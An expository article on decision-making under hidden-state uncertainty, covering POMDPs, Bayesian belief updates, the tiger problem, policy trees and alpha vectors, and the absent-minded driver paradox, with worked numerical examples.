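# Acting under hidden regime uncertainty: how the best action depends on the posterior over hidden states

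## What does it mean to act when the regime is hidden?

Acting under hidden regime uncertainty means choosing what to do when you can't observe some fact that governs the results. A mechanic has to decide whether to stop a machine without seeing how worn its insides are. A central bank sets interest rates before anyone can be sure that a recession has begun. Both have evidence, perhaps a few defective parts or a weak jobs report, but it is noisy, and waiting for more has a downside. Decision theory, statistics, control engineering and operations research (the mathematical study of how to run organisations and systems) all deal with versions of this problem. Their standard answer is that the decision-maker, or *agent*, should assign a probability to each possibility, revise the probabilities as evidence arrives, and use them to choose actions.

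A *hidden state* is a fact that affects the payoff but that the agent cannot observe directly. A *regime* is a hidden state that governs how the environment behaves and lasts through many rounds of acting and observing. One example is the state of the business cycle. Hamilton (2005) points out in *Regime-Switching Models* that many economic variables seem to behave quite differently in downturns. An analyst cannot directly observe which regime the economy is in and has to infer it from the figures.

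### The tiger problem

One small puzzle illustrates most of the ideas. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) introduced it as a modified version of a classic problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward, and does not know which is which. It can open either door, or it can take a small penalty to listen.

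*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) set the numbers that later papers still use for the tiger problem. The reward is 10 for opening the door without the tiger, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85 and on the wrong side with 0.15. Listening does not move the tiger. Opening either door resets the game, with the tiger equally likely to be behind each door.

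The tiger's location is the hidden state. Write *b* for the probability that it is on the left. Before the agent has heard anything, *b* is 0.50, and this starting probability is the *prior*. The *likelihood* of a hidden state is the probability of the evidence if that state were the true one: a roar on the left has likelihood 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. After a roar on the left,

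new *b* = 0.85*b* / (0.85*b* + 0.15(1 − *b*)).

Starting from 0.50, this gives 0.425 / 0.50 = 0.85. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking account of the evidence. For example, suppose the tiger is on the left in 100 of 200 games. A roar is heard on the left in about 85 of those games and in about 15 of the other 100, so the tiger is on the left in about 85 of the 100 games with a roar on the left.

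The posterior equals the signal's accuracy here only because the prior was even. An agent that began with *b* = 0.10 and heard the same roar would move to about 0.39, and would still think the tiger was more likely to be behind the right-hand door. The current posterior, when the agent bases its actions on it, is called a *belief state*, or simply a belief.

### One decision left

Suppose now that the agent has a single action left. It should pick the one with the highest *expected reward*, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. Opening the right-hand door earns 10 if the tiger is on the left and costs 100 if it is not, so its expected reward is

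10*b* − 100(1 − *b*) = 110*b* − 100.

Listening is worth −1 in either hidden state. Opening the right-hand door therefore matches listening at *b* = 0.90 and is better above that. Opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110*b*, so it matches listening at *b* = 0.10 and is better below that. Between these two values, listening is the best action.

| Probability that the tiger is on the left | Open left | Open right | Listen | Best action |
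|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | −94.5 | −1 | open left |
| 0.50 | −45 | −45 | −1 | listen |
| 0.85 | −83.5 | −6.5 | −1 | listen |
| 0.90 | −89 | −1 | −1 | open right or listen |
| 0.95 | −94.5 | 4.5 | −1 | open right |

On the last move, the agent listens only because that keeps both doors shut with the smallest penalty. The information can't improve any later choice, but the rules don't let the agent do nothing without a penalty.

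The cut-offs come from the payoffs alone. *Convex Is Back* (2025), a paper on training neural networks to solve problems of this kind, gives the general formula for one remaining action: open a door if the probability of a tiger behind it is below

(listening reward − prize) / (tiger reward − prize) = (−1 − 10) / (−100 − 10) = 0.10.

The cut-off does not depend on the signal's accuracy, though accuracy does matter when more rounds remain. If the penalty for opening the tiger's door were only 20, the cut-off would rise to about 0.37, and an agent with *b* = 0.85 should open the right-hand door at once on the same evidence.

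The row for 0.85 also shows why knowing the most likely hidden state is not enough to choose the best action. After one roar on the left, the tiger is most likely on the left. If the agent were certain of that, it would open the right-hand door and collect 10. But at 0.85, opening that door has an expected reward of −6.5, which is worse than listening. At 0.95 the most likely state is the same, but opening the right-hand door is correct.

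The agent needs to consider more than the most likely state because it has a cautious option. If it could only choose between the doors, the most likely state would determine the best action, because the right-hand door is better whenever *b* exceeds 0.50. But it can also listen, and the reward for listening is the same wherever the tiger is. Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a robot in an office building that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It could pick the likelier floor and act as if it were there, but it may do better to look for a landmark first.

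### Stages, horizons and policies

Most problems allow more than one action. A *stage* is one round of acting and observing, and the *horizon* is the number of stages left. With a longer horizon, listening both avoids a gamble and provides information that improves later choices. Over a very long horizon, the best plan when starting from even odds is to listen until you have heard two more roars from one side than from the other.

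A plan of this sort is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might be in. When the hidden state matters, the situations are the agent's beliefs about it, so the policy has to give an action for *b* = 0.62 as well as for *b* = 0.97. With a finite horizon, it may also give different actions for the same belief at different stages, because gathering information can be very useful with twenty moves left but is useless on the last move.

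If the process has no natural end, the total reward may be infinite and comparisons between policies break down. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, a number γ below 1 by which each later stage's reward is multiplied. The agent then maximises the expected value of

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where *r*ₜ is the reward *t* stages from now. With γ = 0.95, a prize of 10 that lies ten stages away counts as about 6 today. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts and the agent is back to the one-stage problem. Kaelbling and colleagues offer a second reading of the same sum: it is the expected total reward if the process has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every stage. A discount factor of 0.95 thus describes an agent that faces a 5% risk, each round, that the game is over. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with large language models, uses that value for the tiger problem and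 caps each run at 20 stages, with the rewards and the 85% signal unchanged from 1998.

### MDPs and POMDPs

The standard formal model starts from the case where nothing is hidden. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a tuple (*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*) consisting of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a rule *T* for how actions change the state, and a rule *R* for rewards. The effects of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always knows its current state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history.

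A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, keeps those four parts and adds a set of possible observations Ω and a rule *O* for how likely each observation is. The agent sees these observations instead of the state, and their probabilities depend on the state.

| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | the states | tiger on the left, tiger on the right |
| *A* | the actions | listen, open left, open right |
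| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ | listening leaves the tiger in place; opening a door puts it on either side with probability 0.5 |
| *R*(*s*, *a*) | expected immediate reward | −1 for listening, 10 for the right door, −100 for the tiger |
| Ω | the observations | roar on the left, roar on the right |
| *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) | probability of observation *o* when action *a* has led to state *s*′ | after listening, 0.85 for the true side; after opening a door, 0.5 for each side |

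Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, uses a frog on a lily pond to illustrate the difference between a Markov decision process (MDP) and a partially observable one (POMDP). In an MDP, the frog jumps from pad to pad and always knows where it has landed. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond, and before each jump the frog can try to find out which pad it is on.

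An agent that cannot see the state needs some memory of what it has done and observed, and the belief state is all the memory it needs. Cassandra and colleagues warn that even the best policy that treats observations as states can perform arbitrarily badly, because situations that look the same may need different actions. In the tiger problem, treating each roar as the state would mean opening the right-hand door after any roar on the left, which has an expected reward of −6.5 if the tiger is equally likely to start behind either door.

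### Fixed, unknown and switching

Hidden facts differ in how they change over time and in which part of the model they belong to. The simplest is a *fixed hidden state*, which does not change while the agent gathers evidence. The agent also knows how likely each observation is in each possible state. In the tiger problem, the tiger does not move as long as the agent only listens, so each roar adds evidence about the same fact.

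In other problems, the agent sees the state but does not know the rules. A frog in clear air might know exactly which pad it is on but not how often a jump to the next one succeeds. These are problems of *unknown parameters*. Monahan separates them from POMDPs because a POMDP takes every element of the model as given and leaves only the current state uncertain. The distinction is not strict, though, because an unknown parameter can be treated as a hidden state that stays fixed. In a hidden-parameter MDP, a model that *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) describes, each episode begins with a parameter drawn from a prior distribution, and that parameter affects transitions and rewards until the episode ends. The practical difference is that the parameter may take any of a continuum of values, while the tiger has only two possible locations.

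Finally, a regime may *switch* while the agent is acting. Hamilton's simplest model has two regimes that follow a Markov chain, with a fixed probability of switching from each to the other. If the probability of staying in the new regime is 1, the change is permanent. Hamilton thinks a value below 1 is often more natural, since recessions and financial crises end and governments can reverse policy changes. The analyst in his model infers the regime but takes no actions. Choi, Yeung and Zhang (1999) add actions in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. Their environment has a small number of hidden modes, each with its own MDP, and moves between modes according to a Markov chain. They class the model as a special case of a POMDP. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies a similar setting, in which the agent cannot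 observe the mode and gets no notice when it changes.

Old evidence becomes less informative when the regime can switch, because an observation from last month may describe a regime that has since ended. In the tiger problem, the tiger also moves, but only when the agent opens a door, so the agent always knows when to discard what it has heard.

### Where the theory came from

The idea of using the data collected so far to decide when to stop sampling came from statistics. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences (2008), others had noticed that a sharply one-sided run of data justifies ending an inquiry early, but Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, was the first, in 1943, to formulate the problem mathematically and solve it in general. The US government classified his first full report until after the war. Wald published the theory in a journal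 article, *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and a 1947 book. In the tiger problem's terms, the hidden state is which hypothesis is true, taking another sample is listening, and accepting a hypothesis is opening a door. Monahan accordingly treats Wald's sequential sampling as a special type of POMDP.

Monahan credits the first explicit POMDP to Drake's 1962 MIT doctoral thesis, *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel*. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, then took up the problem within control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Computing the best policy was still hard because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1, so nobody can list the best action for each one. Smallwood and Sondik removed much of that difficulty in 1973 with *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable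 Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. They proved that with finitely many stages left, the best achievable reward, plotted against the belief, is a convex surface made of flat pieces. They also outlined an algorithm that uses this shape and tried it on a machine-maintenance problem.

Kaelbling and colleagues brought these methods from operations research into artificial intelligence. Many planning programs of the time treated the state of the world as known, and one of the more flexible ones labeled facts as true, false or unknown, with no degrees of confidence. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent that is fairly sure of the combination to a lock might try it before looking for more exact knowledge. Being fairly sure is enough there because a wrong combination wastes only a few seconds, but it would not be enough for opening a door in the tiger problem.

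## Why is the posterior all the agent needs to remember?

An agent could store everything it has done and seen, but that record grows with every stage. In the tiger problem each stage has three possible actions and two possible observations, so after ten stages there are about 60 million possible records, and a policy would need an action for each one. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, looks for a summary that does not grow, and the belief is one. With *N* hidden states it takes *N* − 1 numbers, however long the agent has been acting. Under assumptions usually taken for granted in the literature, an agent that keeps only those numbers can do as well as one that keeps the whole record.

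### Updating the belief

While the agent listens, the tiger stays put, so Bayes' rule alone is enough to update the belief. If the hidden state can change, the update needs two steps. Suppose the agent holds belief *b*, takes action *a* and then observes *o*. It first works out where its action has probably left things, before using the observation:

predicted *b*(*s*′) = Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*).

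The sum runs over every state *s* the agent might have started from. This is the *prediction* step. The *correction* step is Bayes' rule applied to the result:

new *b*(*s*′) = *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) × predicted *b*(*s*′) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*).

The denominator is the overall probability of observing *o*, which is the sum of the numerators over all *s*′.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with a corridor of four squares, where square 3 is the goal. The agent can see whether it is on the goal, but the other three squares look alike. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west. If the agent runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start on any of the three non-goal squares. It moves east twice and does not see the goal either time.

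| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 (goal) | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after the first move | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Prediction after the second move | 0.055 | 0.090 | 0.450 | 0.405 |
| Correction: no goal seen | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

In the second row, the agent could have reached square 3 from square 2 by a successful move (0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300) or from square 4 by a failed one (0.1 × 0.333 = 0.033). The agent doesn't see the goal, so it can't be on square 3. The other three squares hold 0.667 of the probability, so the correction divides their entries by 0.667. After the second move the agent is probably on square 4. If it had started on square 1 or 2, it would most likely have reached the goal by now, whereas if it had started on square 4, it would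 have been bumping into the wall.

Prediction often spreads the belief out, and correction usually narrows it. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot in a circular corridor with three identical doors. After one move and one sighting of a door, the robot is fairly sure that it is at a door but not which one. After a second move and a second sighting, it is nearly certain where it is, because of the way the doors are spaced. After a third move it sees only plain corridor, and the belief spreads out again, because the length of each move is uncertain and most of the corridor looks the same.

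### Why the rest of the record adds nothing

Suppose one agent in the tiger problem has heard a single roar on the left, and another has heard left, right, left. Both now hold *b* = 0.85. If they have the same number of stages remaining, they should act the same way, and this holds for agents with equal posteriors in every POMDP.

Let a *plan* be a rule for what to do now and after each possible run of later observations. By the Markov assumption, once the current state is given, the past has no further bearing on what happens next. So the probability of any particular future *f* (a sequence of observations and rewards) under a plan *p* is

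Pr(*f* | record, *p*) = Σₛ *b*(*s*) Pr(*f* | *s*, *p*).

The record appears on the right-hand side only through *b*. If two records lead to the same belief, then under any given plan each future is as likely after one record as after the other. Two agents with these records can choose from the same plans, and each plan is worth the same to both, so a plan that is best for one is best for the other. Statisticians call a summary with this property a *sufficient statistic*.

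The agent doesn't need the record to update the belief either, because the update uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation. This property matters as much as the first, because a summary that was enough to choose today's action but couldn't be updated without the record would not be enough to choose tomorrow's.

The update formula contains the action but not the policy that led to it. The agent chose the action based on its record, so the choice gives it no information about the hidden state beyond what the record already contained. Two agents with different policies will hold the same belief if they take the same actions and see the same things.

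### The belief MDP

An agent cannot see the state, but it always knows its own belief, so a POMDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs, called the *belief MDP*. The actions stay the same. The reward for taking action *a* at belief *b* is the average of the original rewards weighted by the belief, Σₛ *b*(*s*)*R*(*s*, *a*). After action *a*, each observation *o* occurs with probability Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*), and the update then gives one particular new belief, *b*ᵃᵒ.

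For example, an agent whose posterior for the left side is 0.85 will, if it listens, hear the left side again with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745, and its posterior will rise to about 0.97. With probability 0.255 it will hear the right side, and its posterior will fall back to 0.50.

The *value function* *V*ₜ(*b*) is the expected total reward of acting optimally from belief *b* with *t* stages left. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

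*V*ₜ(*b*) = maxₐ [ Σₛ *b*(*s*)*R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₒ Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*ₜ₋₁(*b*ᵃᵒ) ],

with *V*₀ = 0. The best action is whichever one achieves the maximum. Take the agent at 0.85 with two stages left and no discounting. If it listens, it pays 1. It then either opens the right-hand door at 0.97, which is worth about 6.68, or listens again at 0.50, which is worth −1. The total is −1 + 0.745 × 6.68 − 0.255 = 3.72. Opening the right-hand door at once is worth −6.5, plus −1 for the stage that follows, so listening is much better.

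An agent whose reward is defined on its beliefs can't earn more just by believing that it is in a good state, a worry Kaelbling and colleagues raise, because it chooses only its actions and the update then determines its beliefs. If its model is correct, a belief of 0.97 that the tiger is on the left means that the tiger is there in 97% of such cases, so the belief reward equals the average reward the agent will collect. Listening doesn't shift its belief toward a preferred state on average either. From a belief of 0.85, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and to 0.50 with probability 0.255, and 0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.50 = 0.85. Listening helps because a more extreme belief, in either direction, allows a better choice of door.

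### Sticking to the plan

An agent can work out a complete plan at the start or decide afresh after each observation. Under the assumptions used so far, both methods give the same expected reward. A plan's expected reward is the reward for its first action plus the value of its continuation after each observation, weighted by the probability of that observation. If the agent, with its updated belief, could find a better continuation after some possible observation, putting it into the original plan would have raised that plan's expected reward, so the original plan was not optimal. An optimal plan therefore stays optimal at every belief the agent can reach.

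Economists call this property *time consistency*. The two-stage tiger plan has it. If the second roar comes from the right, the plan is to listen once more, and that is still the best move at a belief of 0.50 with one stage left. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) cite a stronger result for agents that remember their past: a strategy is optimal if and only if it is time consistent. Such an agent also gains nothing by choosing actions at random, since Krishnamurthy's version of the Bellman result shows that a policy assigning one action to each belief achieves the optimum.

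All of this assumes that the agent knows the model, remembers what it has seen and done, and aims for the highest expected sum of rewards, and any of these assumptions can fail.

### When the agent does not know the model

The update uses *T* and *O*, so an agent that doesn't know them cannot compute its belief. Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Approximate information state for partially observed systems*, conclude that beliefs work well for planning with a given model but are not ideal for an agent that has to learn as it goes. If the agent treats the unknown parts as one more hidden state, as in a hidden-parameter MDP, the sufficiency argument holds again, but the belief now covers every combination of state and model and can be far larger. An agent with a wrong model is worse off, because it computes a precise posterior that doesn't match how often things happen.

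### When the agent forgets

An agent without memory reacts only to its latest observation. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, show how much reward such an agent can lose with a two-state, two-action example. In state 1, action A earns *r* and moves the agent to state 2, while action B earns −*r* and leaves it there in state 1. In state 2, the actions swap roles. Both states look the same, so the agent can't tell which action is right.

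With *r* = 10 and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that saw the state would collect 200 in total. An agent without memory that always takes the same action at best earns 10 once and then loses 10 at every later stage, for a total of −180. Tossing a coin at every stage raises the expected total to 0. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate between A and B and collect at least 180. Since all of these totals grow in proportion to *r*, the loss from having no memory has no upper limit.

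The belief update explains why alternating works. After action A the agent is in state 2 wherever it started, so the prediction step takes the belief from 0.50 to certainty, and the observations add no information.

This is a worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable problems, although finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

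Forgetting also breaks time consistency. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a driver who must take the second exit from a highway to get home. Getting home is worth 4, taking the first exit leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0, and passing both exits means a night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the exits apart, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

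If he always exits he gets 0, and if he never exits he gets 1. He does better by randomising. If he continues at each exit with probability *p*, he expects

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 2/3. So at the bar his best plan is to exit with probability 1/3, for an expected payoff of 1.33.

Under this plan, he faces the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so when he reaches an exit, he assigns probability 3/5 to its being the first. If he takes that belief as given and chooses a new exit probability for the rest of the trip, his best choice is 2/3. He wants to drop the plan even though his preferences have not changed and he has learned nothing, since he always knew that he would reach an exit. The only exit probability he would not want to revise is 5/9, and its expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is only about 1.19.

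The ordinary argument for time consistency fails here because the driver's belief depends on his own policy. The probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + *p*), where *p* is his chosen probability of driving on. In a POMDP the agent knows which actions it has taken, so its belief doesn't depend on the policy that chose them.

Whether the driver faces a real paradox is disputed. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein offer one way to remove the conflict. If the driver assumes that he will exit with probability 1/3 at any other exit, whatever he does at this one, then exiting and continuing now are both worth 8/5, and he has no reason to abandon the plan. They find both this reasoning and the reasoning that leads to 5/9 appealing, but they call following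 the plan made at the bar "obviously the normative rule of behavior". For someone designing a machine with too little memory, it seems right to choose the policy by how well it does from the outset. If the driver could store a single bit recording whether he had passed an exit, he would get home every time.

### When the rewards do not simply add up

By the sufficiency argument, two agents with the same belief face the same probabilities of future rewards under any given plan. This determines what they should do only if their past rewards don't affect how much they value later ones. An agent that maximizes the expected sum of its rewards meets this condition, because a past loss of 3 lowers the value of every option by 3. Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2018), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, trace the sufficiency of the belief to the linearity of expectation, and note that an agent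 that cares about risk needs further information.

Two agents with the same belief and horizon can have different best actions if they care only about reaching a target total. Suppose that the tiger game ends when a door opens, and that each agent needs a final total of at least 8 to repay a debt. Both hold *b* = 0.50 and have two stages left. The first has not listened yet. It should listen and then open the likelier door, which gives it a total of 9 with probability 0.85. The second has heard one roar from each side and has a total of −2. If it listens again, it can reach 7 at most, so it should open a door now, which gives it a total of 8 with probability 0.50.

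These agents only need to add their running total to the belief, because the penalty for listening is the same wherever the tiger is. In other problems, the cost depends on the hidden state and the agent does not know how much it has spent. In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder (2015) give the example of a house seller who pays a cost for each refused offer but can't observe that cost, which depends on an unknown parameter. They prove that such an agent should track the joint distribution of the hidden state and the cost so far. For instance, the seller needs the probability that the market is bad and they have already spent a lot.

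One kind of risk aversion avoids most of this burden. If the agent minimises the expected value of e^(θ*C*), where *C* is the total cost and θ is a positive number that sets its risk aversion, then past costs become a multiplying factor. The agent then needs only a distribution over hidden states, which it updates like the posterior, except that it also multiplies the weight of each state by e^(θ*c*), where *c* is the cost it would have just incurred in that state. High-cost possibilities therefore count for more than their probability. Laschos and colleagues extend the method to sums of exponentials, with one such distribution for each term.

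Some goals concern the belief itself. Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, consider a drone that must search a grid until it assigns some square at least a set probability of containing the target. A reward on hidden states can't easily express this goal, but the belief is still enough to act on because the drone can check it against the required probability. If the drone must reach several such goals in order, it also needs to remember which ones it has reached.

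### Summaries other than the belief

The belief is sufficient but not always necessary. In the two-state example, the agent needs to remember only its last action after the first move. In the long-horizon tiger problem, an agent that listens until one side leads by two roars needs to remember only the current lead, which is −1, 0 or 1 while it is still listening. Some programs store whole policies this way, as small graphs. *Approximate information state for approximate planning and reinforcement learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2020) defines an *information state* as any function of the record from which the agent can compute its expected reward and predict the function's own next value. Both the belief and the full record meet these conditions.

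*Predictive state representations*, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in 2001, do not use hidden states. Instead, the agent stores the probabilities of things it could observe if it took certain actions. In the tiger problem it needs only *q*, the probability that the next roar will come from the left if it listens. Since *q* = 0.15 + 0.7*b*, it contains the same information as the belief. The agent can update *q* without referring to the tiger's location. After a roar on the left the new value is (*q* − 0.1275)/*q*, and after a roar on the right it is 0.1275/(1 − *q*). Starting from 0.50, a roar on the left gives 0.745, the same figure as before. A POMDP with *N* hidden states never needs more than *N* such predictions.

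Such a summary suits an agent without a model, because the agent can check its prediction of the next roar against the roar it then hears, but may never find out which hidden state it was in. Subramanian and colleagues also relax the two conditions. If a summary gives the expected reward and its own next value only approximately, a policy based on it falls short of the optimum by a limited amount, and the limit shrinks with the two errors. An agent can therefore learn a usable summary from data without computing a posterior.

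## How does the best action depend on the posterior and on the stages left?

With one stage left in the tiger problem, the agent listens if its probability that the tiger is behind the left door is between 0.10 and 0.90, and otherwise opens a door. With more stages left, it has to compare whole plans, because its first action affects what it will know later. Each plan's expected reward is linear in the belief, which makes the plans easier to compare.

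### Policy trees and alpha vectors

A *policy tree* is a complete plan for a fixed number of stages. Its root is the first action. For each possible observation, a branch leads from the root to a smaller tree that covers the remaining stages. In one two-stage tree for the tiger problem, the agent listens first, then opens the right-hand door if it hears a roar on the left, or listens again if it hears a roar on the right.

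Someone who knew where the tiger was could easily work out what this tree earns on average. If the tiger is on the left, the agent pays 1 to listen, then wins 10 with probability 0.85 and pays another 1 with probability 0.15:

−1 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.15 × (−1) = 7.35.

If the tiger is on the right, the same tree earns

−1 + 0.15 × (−100) + 0.85 × (−1) = −16.85.

The pair (7.35, −16.85) is the tree's *alpha vector*, the list of its expected rewards, one for each hidden state. The agent doesn't know the state, so it weights the two numbers by its belief:

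7.35*b* − 16.85(1 − *b*) = 24.2*b* − 16.85.

This is a straight line that rises from −16.85 at *b* = 0 to 7.35 at *b* = 1. With three hidden states, the beliefs fill a triangle and each tree gives a plane over the triangle.

Longer trees get their alpha vectors from shorter ones. If tree *p* starts with action *a* and continues with the smaller tree *p*(*o*) after observation *o*, then

α*ₚ*(*s*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σₛ′ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) Σₒ *O*(*s*′, *a*, *o*) α*ₚ₍ₒ₎*(*s*′).

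The value function at a belief is the height of the highest line there, but the number of lines grows very quickly with the number of stages. A tree with *t* stages has (|Ω|*ᵗ* − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) nodes, each with an action, where |Ω| is the number of observations. *Exact Belief State Planning*, a 2022 textbook chapter, counts the trees by raising the number of actions to the number of nodes. The tiger problem has 3 trees with one stage, 27 with two, 2,187 with three and 14,348,907 with four.

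Most of these trees are not the best choice at any belief. MIT's *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025), a set of lecture slides, includes one that looks sensible, which is to listen once and then open the door on the side away from the roar. It is worth −1 + 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −7.5 at every belief, whereas listening twice is worth −2. The tree has to open a door after a single roar, and it ignores what the agent believed beforehand. An agent following this tree that was 97% sure the tiger was on the left, and then heard a roar on the right, would open the left-hand door.

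The textbook chapter gives a similar example, in which a carer can feed, sing to or ignore a baby and must judge from its crying whether it is hungry. There are again 27 two-stage plans, and 25 of them are not best at any belief. Programs for solving POMDPs rely on discarding such plans.

### Why the surface is convex

The slope of the upper surface of a set of lines never decreases from left to right, because one line can rise above another only if it has a greater slope. The surface is therefore *convex*, meaning that a straight line drawn between any two points on it never passes below it. It is also *piecewise linear*, meaning that it is made of straight pieces.

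Convexity also follows from an argument about information. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent's belief will be 0.15 or 0.85. If the agent sees the result, it can choose the best plan for that belief. If it doesn't, its belief is the average, 0.50, and it needs one plan for both cases. The informed agent could follow that same plan whatever the result, so on average it does at least as well. With two stages left in the tiger problem, the value is 3.72 at either 0.15 or 0.85 but only −2 at 0.50.

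Kaelbling and colleagues give the same intuition in terms of certainty. The agent knows enough to pick an appropriate action near the edges of the belief space, but not in the middle. They add that the bowl-shaped value function may be tilted, so the most uncertain belief need not be the worst. If one hidden state is bad whatever the agent does, being sure of it can be worse than being unsure.

The lines stay straight over many stages, even though Bayes' rule is not linear in the belief. The new belief after an observation is a fraction whose denominator, Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*), depends on *b*. The Bellman equation multiplies the value after each observation by that same probability, so the two cancel. Krishnamurthy uses this cancellation to prove the result by working backwards from the last stage: if the value function with *t* stages left is the maximum of finitely many linear functions, then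 so is the one with *t* + 1. Krishnamurthy's version minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, so its value function is concave instead of convex.

The pieces of the surface divide the beliefs into regions, with one best tree in each. A tree that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief between them, because a line that is at least as high as another at two points is at least as high everywhere between them. An agent that starts in a region can follow that region's tree by branching on what it observes, without updating its belief.

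Two neighbouring regions of the posterior may share a first action and differ only in later ones. *POMDP Value Iteration Example*, an online tutorial, works through a problem with two states, two actions and three observations. With two stages left, there are four regions. Three of them start with the same action, and two of those three are neighbours that differ in later actions. The value function is simpler with three stages left than with two, so a longer horizon doesn't always make it more complicated.

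### Two stages left

Suppose now that the agent in the tiger problem does not discount later rewards. With two stages left there are five regions, and the best tree in each starts with listening.

| Belief that the tiger is on the left | After a roar on the left | After a roar on the right | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | open left | open left | 9 − 110*b* |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | listen | open left | 7.35 − 24.2*b* |
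| 0.39 to 0.61 | listen | listen | −2 |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | open right | listen | 24.2*b* − 16.85 |
| 0.98 to 1 | open right | open right | 110*b* − 101 |

With two stages left, opening a door first can't be better than listening first. Opening a door resets the game, so the agent faces even odds with one action left and listens, for a reward of −1. An agent that listens first also gets −1, but it listens before choosing a door. It can still open the door it had in mind, or change its mind if the roar comes from the wrong side.

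With two stages left, opening a door first can be as good as listening first. Kaelbling and colleagues don't mention this when they conclude that the two-stage policy always starts by listening. If the agent's belief *b* that the tiger is on the left is above 0.98, it will open the right-hand door after listening whatever it hears, because even a roar on the right would leave *b* above 0.90. Listening first therefore doesn't change its choice, and either order has an expected total of 110*b* − 101. The same tie holds for the left-hand door when *b* is below 0.02.

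The tie depends on the pointless final listen. In MIT's simplified version, nothing more happens after a door opens, so an agent that opens at once avoids the last stage's penalty. Opening the right-hand door is then worth 110*b* − 100 and is strictly best when *b* is above about 0.969. A small change in what happens after a door opens thus changes when the agent should open it, even though the tiger, the signal and the rewards are the same.

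### Three and four stages left

With three stages left, the agent at an even belief has time to listen twice and then decide. It pays 1 for the first roar, which leaves it 85% sure of the tiger's side with two stages left, a position worth 3.72. The total is

−1 + 3.72 = 2.72.

With three stages left, an agent that starts with no information can expect a positive total reward for the first time. But opening a door immediately is never strictly best, however confident the agent is, because it leaves two stages from an even belief, which are worth −2. Two stages aren't enough to gather evidence and act on it profitably. There are now seven regions, and the best plan in each starts with listening. Above about 0.997, opening immediately ties with listening first, because even two roars on the right would not stop the agent from opening the right-hand door.

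Opening becomes strictly best with four stages left. The agent can now open a door and still have three stages for the next game, which are worth 2.72. Opening the right-hand door is therefore worth

110*b* − 100 + 2.72 = 110*b* − 97.28.

The best tree that starts with listening is worth about 9.26*b* − 3.26 at nearby beliefs. This line crosses the line for opening the right-hand door at *b* = 0.933, so above that the agent should open that door at once. By symmetry, it should open the left-hand door below 0.067. Between these values are three listening regions, with boundaries at 0.39 and 0.61, so there are again five regions in total.

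An agent that starts the four-stage problem at an even belief uses the extra stage to listen again rather than to play a second game. It opens a door only if it hears three roars in a row from the same side. After two matching roars, its belief is 0.970 and it has two stages left, and the best action in the two-stage table is to listen once more. Its expected total is 2.42, compared with 2.72 for three stages. An extra stage can lower the expected total because the agent must act in every stage and has no action that leaves its total unchanged.

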